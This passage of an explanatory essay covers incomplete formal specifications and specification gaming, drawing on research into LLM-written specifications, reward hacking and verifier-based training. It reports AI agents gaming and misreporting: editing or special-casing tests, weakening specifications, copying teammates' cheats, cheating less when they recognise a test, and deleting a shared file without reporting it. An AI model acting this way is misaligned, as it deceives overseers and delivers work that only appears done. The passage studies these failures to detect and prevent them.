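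The two faults call for opposite repairs, since somebody has to strengthen Q and weaken P. Yet both let bad programs through. The contract as a whole requires only that

$$P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,y)$$

for every input x and output y. When P is false, this implication is true whatever y is, so a version of changeCase that turned "+" into "Q" would also verify. The overly strong precondition does further damage elsewhere, because the verifier will reject any program that quite properly calls the method with "+".

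In the extreme case, P is false for every input and the contract allows everything. Misu and colleagues found this in the output of Houdini, an older tool that generates many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps even those that contradict each other. Among Houdini's verified contracts that had a postcondition, 90.7 percent had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

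A single coverage score gives little help with such repairs. FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, scores a specification by the fraction of mutated programs that fail to verify against it. With 33 mutants of changeCase, the flawed contract scores 0.36, an empty specification scores 0.09 and an exact one scores 0.94. These scores rank the specifications correctly but are hard to interpret. The empty specification should score 0, and scores higher only because the verifier cannot complete an unrelated range check in mutated code. The exact specification cannot score above 0.94, because two of the 33 mutants behave just like the original. Removing the faulty precondition repairs one of the flawed contract's two defects but raises its score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

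Spec-Harness changes the data and leaves the program as it is. It takes a correct pair of input and output, such as "a" and "A", and uses the verifier to check whether the contract accepts it. Then it changes the output, say to "B", and checks whether the contract rejects the new pair. The flawed contract accepts both. Spec-Harness also checks whether the precondition admits valid inputs and excludes those on which the method fails. The four checks are scored separately, so a low score shows which clause to repair and whether to loosen or tighten it.

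### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for what proofs had missed in three systems that run across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, keep identical copies of a service on several machines so that it survives crashes. The third, Chapar, is a replicated data store.

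| Where the bug was | Number of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The formula does not require the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

One of the specification bugs, in IronFleet, concerned requests that the network sometimes delivers twice. The server recognised the duplicate and carried out the request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch the protection off, and the modified program still passed verification. On that server, a request to add one to a counter could add two if it was delivered twice.

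IronFleet's developers confirmed that the formula had no such requirement but disputed that this was a bug. They said that they had known about the omission, that the guarantee as they understood it did not include this protection, and that the application running on top could filter out duplicates itself. By their account, the specification was deliberately loose. Fonseca and colleagues considered it incomplete because applications generally expect the protection and would give wrong results without it. In response, the developers added a comment to the source code explaining the gap, which at least warns people who build applications on IronFleet.

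This omission would also have been hard to find by making one small change at a time, because the altered program passed verification only when several matching changes were made together. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that made random changes to IronFleet's code and tried it on three functions. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third to produce a version that lacked the protection and still passed.

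The other specification bug was an assertion that could never fail, in a program that used Chapar. The program tested whether a post had been uploaded and, if so, asserted that the post was not empty. It should have asserted that the accompanying *photo* was not empty.

Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting code were false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Another of the 11 made Verdi's lead server run out of stack memory and crash when a second server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. This bug is harder to classify, because the function that crashed came from verified code and the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues group it with the connecting code, but an engineer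 could just as well say that the specification had omitted a limit on memory.

Omissions in specifications may be more common than the table suggests. Testing a running server can reveal a crash, but the two specification bugs didn't make any current server misbehave and would have mattered only after a later change to the code. The three systems were also research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for firm proportions.

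### Specifications written by language models

Formal specifications take experts a long time to write, and researchers increasingly use language models to write them. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, nearly all written by language models. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 35.6 percent both accepted most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the altered ones. If developers trained a model to maximise the verifier's acceptance rate, they would reward specifications without postconditions, and the omission would become specification gaming.

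Most of those specifications came from older models, but newer models show the same gap. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol, produced contracts that verified for 88 percent of the methods in one benchmark and 74 percent in a harder one. By the same standard of accepting and rejecting outputs, the contracts were adequate for 60 percent of methods in the first benchmark and 25 percent in the second. When the agent could also consult the Spec-Harness scores while it worked, the adequacy figures rose to 75 and 41 percent on tests it had not seen. The standard is approximate, and matched the judgment of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

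The models in that study saw only the code, with class and method names replaced by neutral ones, so they had to infer each method's purpose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models both the code and a description of what the program should do. They used 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect, and did not tell the models which. An incorrect program should fail verification against a specification that matches the description, but some passed against the generated specifications. Some of these specifications were too weak to exclude the bug. In other cases, the code misled the model into writing the bug into the specification as a requirement. Specifications of this second kind are wrong rather than incomplete, so adding properties would not repair them. More elaborate prompting did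 not fully solve either problem.

Other studies find that models have more trouble with the formal language than with the meaning. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions, given the intended behaviour described in English or in partial formal contracts. The models preserved that behaviour in 92 percent of the preconditions and postconditions, but VeriFast verified only 31.4 percent of the functions. Most of the errors were in the annotations that VeriFast needs to reason about memory.

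Yang and colleagues had six models write specifications for 164 short programming problems in Rocq, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. One of the six, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then checked all the specifications, including its own. It tried to prove that each one accepted the correct outputs in a large set of tests, and it also looked for wrong outputs that the specification accepted. Gemini's own specifications had the highest pass rate, at 28.05 percent of the problems, and the worst model's had the lowest, at 1.22 percent. Much of the failure must come from the prover, because even specifications by human experts passed the tests of correct outputs on only 30.49 percent of the problems when Gemini did the proving. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the prover was too weak, though a completed proof is still good evidence about the specification.

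None of the specifications that accepted all the correct outputs accepted a wrong one. This seems to contradict the results for Java, but the models in this study had an English description as well as correct code, and the problems were simple. The test was also fairly lenient, with only ten wrong outputs per problem. Together, the studies suggest that models write their weakest specifications when they aren't told what the program is for, and that even when they are told, code that does something else can mislead them.

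### Tasks too complex to specify

All these methods assume that somebody could write down the missing property. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give two reasons why this is often impossible. First, some tasks are too complex. They measure a specification's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can decide, for any given program, whether it meets the specification, and they mention a conjecture that for many tasks this would take more than a million lines of code. Second, some tasks, such as moderating hateful posts, are hard to specify because people disagree about the right result.

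Taken literally, their measure is too demanding. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every other program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet a short formula can define sorting. But the argument still holds if we measure the length of the formula instead. Even for leftpad, a proof about visual alignment would have to take into account the core Unicode standard, which is 1,243 pages long, and according to Computer Things, probably no one could express "people will perceive the output as being visually aligned" in mathematics at all.

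The usual reply is that an incomplete specification can still be useful. Each property that an engineer proves rules out some bad behaviour, even if other bad behaviour remains. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this and praise type systems, which catch whole classes of bugs before the program runs. You can't tell from the type of inc that the function subtracts, but the type does guarantee that the function never returns text.

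The study of distributed systems also supports the reply. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the three verified systems and looked specifically for errors in the protocols that the servers use to coordinate, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found none, but counted 12 in a single year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs do seem to have excluded the kind of error they covered.

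How much such a proof helps depends on which errors it leaves possible. The disk-space agent's formula ruled out deleting other accounts' files, which is a real protection, but it didn't protect the file that mattered most. Engineers can protect the backups in some other way if they know that the proof covers only file ownership, but they probably won't if they take the verifier's YES as approval of the whole routine.

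Partial specification helps less when people disagree about what a system should do, because they have to agree on a property before they can prove it. For these cases, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying how the decision is made. They compare this to criminal law, where societies have never defined the correct punishment for every case but have written constitutions that set how laws are made and changed. In one system they describe, donors, recipients, volunteers and a charity all have a say in who receives donated food. A verifier could check that such a system counts votes according to the rules, but not that the food went to the right people.

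## Specification gaming: scoring well against the purpose of the score

An incomplete formal specification can allow a harmful program, but it doesn't create an incentive to write one. A reward can create that incentive, because harmful behaviour sometimes earns a higher reward than acceptable behaviour. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming, in a 2020 DeepMind article, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

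In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is off the table when the block is on top of another. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

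Specification gaming can also happen when people judge the results. In a simulated grasping task, an agent that learned from human feedback held its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what people wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises rewards should be pleased with the upside-down block. They compare the block with Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That move also surprised experts, but it helped AlphaGo win the game, which is what its designers wanted.

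### When a proxy is hackable

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a mathematical definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare two reward functions, a proxy that training uses and a true reward that expresses what people want. Let J̃(π) and J(π) be the totals that a policy π can expect under each. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

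$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi')<J(\pi),$$

so that a switch from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

The disk-space agent earned a reward for every gigabyte it deleted. Suppose the backup archive takes up 50 gigabytes and we measure returns over 30 days. The proxy return is the number of gigabytes deleted. The true return is the value to the company, where each gigabyte of lasting free space adds 1 and losing the backups subtracts 400.

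| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old logs | 200 | 200 |
| Delete the archive every morning | 1,500 | −400 |

Switching from doing nothing to deleting logs raises both returns. Switching from deleting logs to deleting the archive raises the proxy return by 1,300 and lowers the true return by 600, so the proxy is hackable. If an administrator removes the agent's permission to delete backups, only two policies remain and the same proxy is unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the reward.

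A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks the obvious policies correctly. Suppose the backups are out of reach and one runaway log file is causing most of the trouble. Doing nothing again returns 0 on both measures. Deleting only the runaway log has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 90, and deleting every disposable file returns 100 on both, so the two measures rank these three policies in the same order. But the agent could also toss a coin to choose between doing nothing and deleting every disposable file, which averages 50 on both measures. Switching to this policy from deleting only the runaway log raises the proxy return from 10 to 50 but lowers the true return from 90 to 50.

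Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Nearly every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable.

Training on a hackable proxy can still end well. In the coin-toss example, deleting every disposable file earns the highest proxy return and is also the best policy for the company, but in the archive example, the worst policy earns the highest proxy return.

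### The search that favours the gap

Unlike the other two failures, specification gaming depends on a search that favours the bad candidate. Suppose that 1 in every 100 candidate policies games the reward, and that those policies outscore all the others. An engineer who picks a candidate at random has a 1 percent chance of getting a gaming policy. If the engineer instead samples n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is

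$$1-0.99^{\,n},$$

which is about 63 percent for n = 100 and more than 99 percent for n = 500. If the bad candidates merely tied with the good ones, and the engineer broke ties at random, the chance would stay at 1 percent however many candidates the engineer sampled.

A better algorithm can make a flawed reward more dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, and that correct rewards therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

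In the best-known case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly as they reappeared. OpenAI reported that the boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet on average scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

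DeepMind's article classes the points as reward shaping, which means extra rewards on the way to a goal that make learning easier. Shaping is safe if it is potential-based. In the simplest version, the designer chooses a measure of progress Φ, and a move from state s to state s′ earns

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If Φ is the percentage of the course completed, a boat that goes from 40 to 50 and back to 40 gains 10 and then loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. The green blocks, however, gave the boat points on every lap without taking any away.

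The learning algorithm worked correctly, since circling was worth more points. A different random seed might therefore not have helped, though it could have helped with the disk-space agent's file-sorter. The failure was not goal misgeneralization either, because the feedback was wrong.

### Two opposite meanings of "specification"

The circling boat satisfies its specification under the 2020 definition, but an agent that cheats in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, violates its specification.

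ImpossibleBench changes the tests in existing programming problems so that the tests contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires the function to return 5 for 2 + 2. A program that follows the description fails that test, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that returns 5 for that one input or editing the test file. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent cheats. The specification here is the written description, and the tests are a faulty check on it.

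Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, independently developed almost the same design. One test in each problem expects a wrong output, and they say a model that passes all the tests has "gamed its specification". Here "specification" means the set of tests, so code that exploits the specification in this paper would violate it in the other paper's sense.

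Both usages are consistent, and in both studies the cheating agent meets the stated criterion, which is to pass the tests. But when a developer reads that an agent failed because of "a flaw in the specification", where they look for the flaw depends on which meaning they have in mind. A developer who uses the 2020 meaning should correct the reward or the tests, while one who uses the ImpossibleBench meaning may rewrite a description that was already right and leave the faulty tests in place.

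*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss a hack, so the benchmark plants known exploits in ordinary computer tasks, where a program can detect when an agent uses one.

"Reward hacking" also has two meanings. It can mean exploiting the reward used in training, but many researchers apply the term to exploiting any check, including tests an agent faces after training, when no reward is involved.

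### What makes models game more or less

The boat's training directly rewarded circling. With today's language models, it is harder to tell when the model found a shortcut. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models game benchmarks "without overfitting", so the cause need not be training on the benchmark itself. Earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts on other tasks. An agent can also find a shortcut during the task by running the tests, seeing which one fails and changing its code until they all pass.

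Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for the influence of earlier training. They built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, the model records sales and can reach its quarterly quota only by logging invalid ones. In another, a file that should describe one of the model's tasks is empty. A script checks only that there is an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by summarising an article it has never seen.

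In the customer-service setting, the model is instructed to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It counts as gaming to the extent that it leaves out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones. In each setting, "specification" means whatever is used to score the model, whether a quota, a script or a customer's rating.

All the frontier models gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the experiment on training does not depend on that ranking. It compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first to reason before it answers.

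The gaming rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average across models, the rate rose by 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to game from similar training tasks, since reasoning training relies heavily on mathematics and programming.

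Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The researchers also could not tell whether training had rewarded actual exploits or taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

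When the prompt forbade the particular exploit, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the programming ones. The developer must also know the exploit in advance to write such a prompt.

When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 flag an impossible task for a human instead of submitting code, its cheating rate on one part of ImpossibleBench fell from 54 to 9 percent. Much of its cheating apparently depended on having no approved way to report the conflict. The effect varied by model when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip or abandon tasks they could not solve. Gaming fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed level or rose slightly for the rest.

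### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test each. Vaid told every agent not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs. Vaid also gave them an honest way out by telling them to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task "as specified". As in ImpossibleBench, the specification is the written task, so an agent violates it by passing the faulty test.

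The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their members' submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among lone agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Teamwork therefore contributed little to the first cheats. The sentence described how the system would score the task but not what the task was for.

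When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it showed only honest work. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, and the cheat shows them how to pass a test that every correct program fails.

Experiments that changed only the label support both. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The label therefore had an effect, but most agents still copied the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

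A shared record can thus replace some of the searching that training did for the boat, because once one agent finds the shortcut, the rest no longer have to. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30 percent three rounds later, although nothing in the record was labelled as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

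When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures do not measure how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

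### Do the newest models cheat less?

News reports in December 2026, including Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

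News reports compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with other companies' models, not with the two companies' own older models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

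| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Older models have also had low rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. The much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0 percent, and the highest rate for any model was 13.9 percent.

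Gray Swan also uses a broader notion of gaming than ImpossibleBench. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating that it counts: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. No single text serves as the specification. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. That may be gaming, but the deletion alone does not show it, since an agent could also delete such a file because it wrongly believes nobody needs it.

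Cheating rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even for one model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's experiments and in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, still in development, and about 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

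The post also gives a reason to doubt low cheating rates. In one environment with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so some of the improvement may be real. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its cheating rate on recognisable tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

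The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives a less favourable picture than the December headlines. Every model tested for cheating attempted it, and models did not reliably report what they had done. This is compatible with a rate of 0.8 percent, because a model that cheats once in 125 runs has still attempted to cheat.

### Does gaming require knowing the purpose?

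Most definitions of specification gaming don't require the system to know what its designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues mention only the specification and the intended outcome, and Skalse and colleagues mention only two returns. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* defines reward hacking as behaviour that an imperfect reward function scores highly but that should have scored low "according to the reward function designer's intent". Under this definition, the designer must have an intent, but the system may know nothing about it. For example, OpenAI's boat agent learned from points and had no way to find out the purpose of a race.

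The other answer is that a language model may have misunderstood the task, which we don't usually call cheating. If a test contradicts a description and the prompt doesn't settle which one counts, a model that follows the test may be making a reasonable guess. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities they did not notice. But they reply that in most of the settings at least one model had a low rate of specification gaming, which suggests that a model could work out what was wanted.

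There is good evidence that recent models often know when they are gaming a score in a way users don't want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

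An agent that knows a rule may still not recognize that it is breaking it. MIRI quotes a finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes in one study included an explicit rationale, and that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Agents in Vaid's experiments often justified a cheat by pointing out that the system had accepted one before. These explanations may be sincere, or they may leave out the real cause, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its behaviour. Vaid therefore gives more weight to the experiments that changed the label than to what the agents wrote.

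If the definition required knowledge, it would exclude the boat and the Lego arm, although the reward is flawed and training finds the flaw in the same way whether or not the agent knows. Nobody could call a failure gaming until they had established what the model knew, which is much harder than establishing what it scored. Knowledge is better treated as a separate fact about each case. It matters for blame, as in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and it affects how much an explanation can help. A clearer description can help an agent that has misunderstood a task. But Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions from the start, and when the record showed an accepted cheat, 82 percent of them cheated even after a teammate had posted a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule.

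## When an optimizer exploits a formal specification

In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and has to write a program together with a proof that the program satisfies it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem, LC0033, that was meant to require a program that sorts a list of whole numbers and removes the duplicates. The paper reports that a model solved it with a program that returns an empty list for every input. The proof was valid, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

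An empty list also satisfied the sorting formula in the earlier example, but that formula did not mention the contents of the input at all. This one does. For an input list l and an output list r, it requires that r is in order and that

$$\forall x:\quad x\in r\iff\big(x\in l\;\wedge\;\mathrm{count}(x,r)=1\big),$$

where count(x, r) is the number of times x occurs in r.

If a number is in the output, the left side is true, so the right side must be true too, which means that the number comes from the input and occurs in the output exactly once. This rules out invented numbers and duplicates. If a number is missing from the output, the left side is false, so the right side must be false too, and it always is, because the number occurs zero times in the output. A program can therefore drop any number and still meet the specification.

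The formula accepts any list of distinct numbers from the input in increasing order. A program can keep or drop each number, so an input with k distinct numbers has 2ᵏ acceptable outputs. One example in the problem file has the input [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], which contains six distinct numbers. The formula accepts 64 outputs for it, including [3, 123] and the empty list, but only [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] is correct. The formula would exclude the other 63 if it also required that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input, and separately that no number occurs in the output twice.

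When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poorly translated. They still count these as valid problems, though "different tasks than originally intended". That is defensible for a test of proving skill. The problem file for LC0033 doesn't describe the purpose in words, so the model that solved it may not have had enough information to identify the intended task.

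Lean accepts both a program that returns an empty list and a correct sorting program, so searching for accepted programs doesn't directly favor either. But proving things about an empty list is much easier than proving them about a sorting program, so a model that gets only five attempts, as in this benchmark, is more likely to pass with the empty list.

### A verifier as the reward

Training can increase this advantage. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used the Dafny verifier to reward a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model was trained on programming exercises that had both an English description and a formal specification. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The reward was also 0 if the model had altered the specification or switched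 off the verifier.

Suppose the model's honest attempts at a hard problem always compile but verify only one time in ten. They earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 on average. If the specification also accepts a one-line program that always returns 0, that program earns 1 every time. Training will favour it, even though an honest program that verifies would also earn 1.

On problems kept out of training, the mean reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum. The training system logged the model's answers to five of these problems at regular intervals, and Tan read them. The programs had become short and repetitive, and some had passed only because of flaws in the specifications. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the formula required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's whole program set the result to 0. This example involves both an incomplete specification and specification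 gaming. Five problems are too few to show how much of the increase in reward came from such exploits.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny problems in the vericoding benchmark on how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution the specification gave away and how difficult the problem was. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 problems. The table shows held-out results before and after filtering.

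| Training run | Model size | Attempts per problem | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 7 billion | 1 | Mean reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered problems | 7 billion | 1 | Mean reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered problems, with error messages | 30 billion | Up to 4 | Problems verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The mean rewards include partial credit for programs that merely compile. If R is the mean reward and v is the share of programs that verified, then

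$$\frac{R-0.1}{0.9}\;\le\;v\;\le\;R.$$

For R = 0.581, between 53 and 58 percent of the programs verified. For R = 0.097, the lower limit is below zero, so possibly none did, although the thesis's abstract describes 9.7 percent as a verified pass rate.

The fall from 58.1 to 9.7 percent also doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was gaming, because the filter removed easy problems along with flawed ones and the filtered set drew on seven additional sources. The filtered run had reached 24.7 percent before its performance collapsed.

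The 31.1 percent in the last row comes from a larger model that could try each problem four times and read the verifier's error messages between attempts. Its improvement from 5.4 percent shows the effect of training better than the comparison with 9.7 percent does. The extra attempts seem to have helped little, since 87 of the 90 held-out successes in the logs came on the first attempt.

### Gaming a complete specification

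In one of the five problems that Tan inspected, the model gamed a specification that left nothing out. In this problem, Farm-area, a program takes the sides of a farm, a and b, and has to return the remaining area. A helper function in the problem file defines this area as ab − a − b + 1, and the specification requires the program's result to equal the helper's value. For a 10 by 8 farm, the program must return 63.

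*DafnyCert* calls a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. A strong specification can still be wrong, like the formula that requires inc to subtract one. The Farm-area specification is both strong and correct, while the Cowbell Packing specification permits infinitely many outputs.

The model's program only called the helper function and returned its value. Anyone who needed the area could use this program, but it was no use to Tan, who wanted the training to teach the model to write algorithms and prove them correct. Although the program met every requirement on its behaviour, the policy that produced it did not serve the purpose of the reward.

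A rule against calling the helper would restrict how the model writes the program without changing what the program does, so the lack of such a rule does not make the specification incomplete. Bursuc and colleagues impose such a rule by marking helper functions as "ghost", which lets proofs refer to them but stops running programs from calling them. They consider this only a partial remedy. In Farm-area, the model could still copy ab − a − b + 1 from the helper, though for such a simple problem the honest solution is the same expression.

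Even a complete specification does not prevent gaming by a policy that can change it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, describe three ways a model can do this. It can weaken the postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthen the precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The verifier will then approve a program that may violate the original specification.

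Their reward therefore lets an audit override the verifier. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the program for unproved assumptions. A program that verifies and passes the audit scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies against an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that relies on an unproved assumption scores −2 or less. With this reward, held-out success at writing verified programs rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on one Dafny benchmark.

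The audit only catches changes to the formula that the model received, so in Cowbell Packing it would reject any change to the postcondition but accept the program that returns 0.

### Incomplete specifications that nobody games

The postcondition of Cowbell Packing, that the result is at least 0, also appears in *DafnyCert* with a program that doesn't exploit it. The program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. If the only rung is at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, it correctly returns 462. The tool replaced the whole program with one that returns 0, and Dafny verified that as well. The specification is just as incomplete as Cowbell Packing's, but the original program solves the ladder problem even though the postcondition doesn't require it to.

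Such specifications are common. *DafnyCert* examined 3,910 specifications and found that 3,323 permitted more than one output for some input, though this may be deliberate in some cases.

Professional programmers also make mistakes in specifications without noticing. Engineers at Amazon Web Services wrote specifications for a library of C code and checked the library against them with a verifier. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these specifications to other verification tools and found several errors in them (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). Amazon then reviewed its existing proofs and fixed many similar errors. Priya and colleagues found no new bugs in the library itself. The engineers had written it for people to use, and nothing rewarded them for finding incorrect code that would pass verification.

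Rewarding programs for passing these checks during training might have led to gaming. In a related experiment, described in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features settled each decision.

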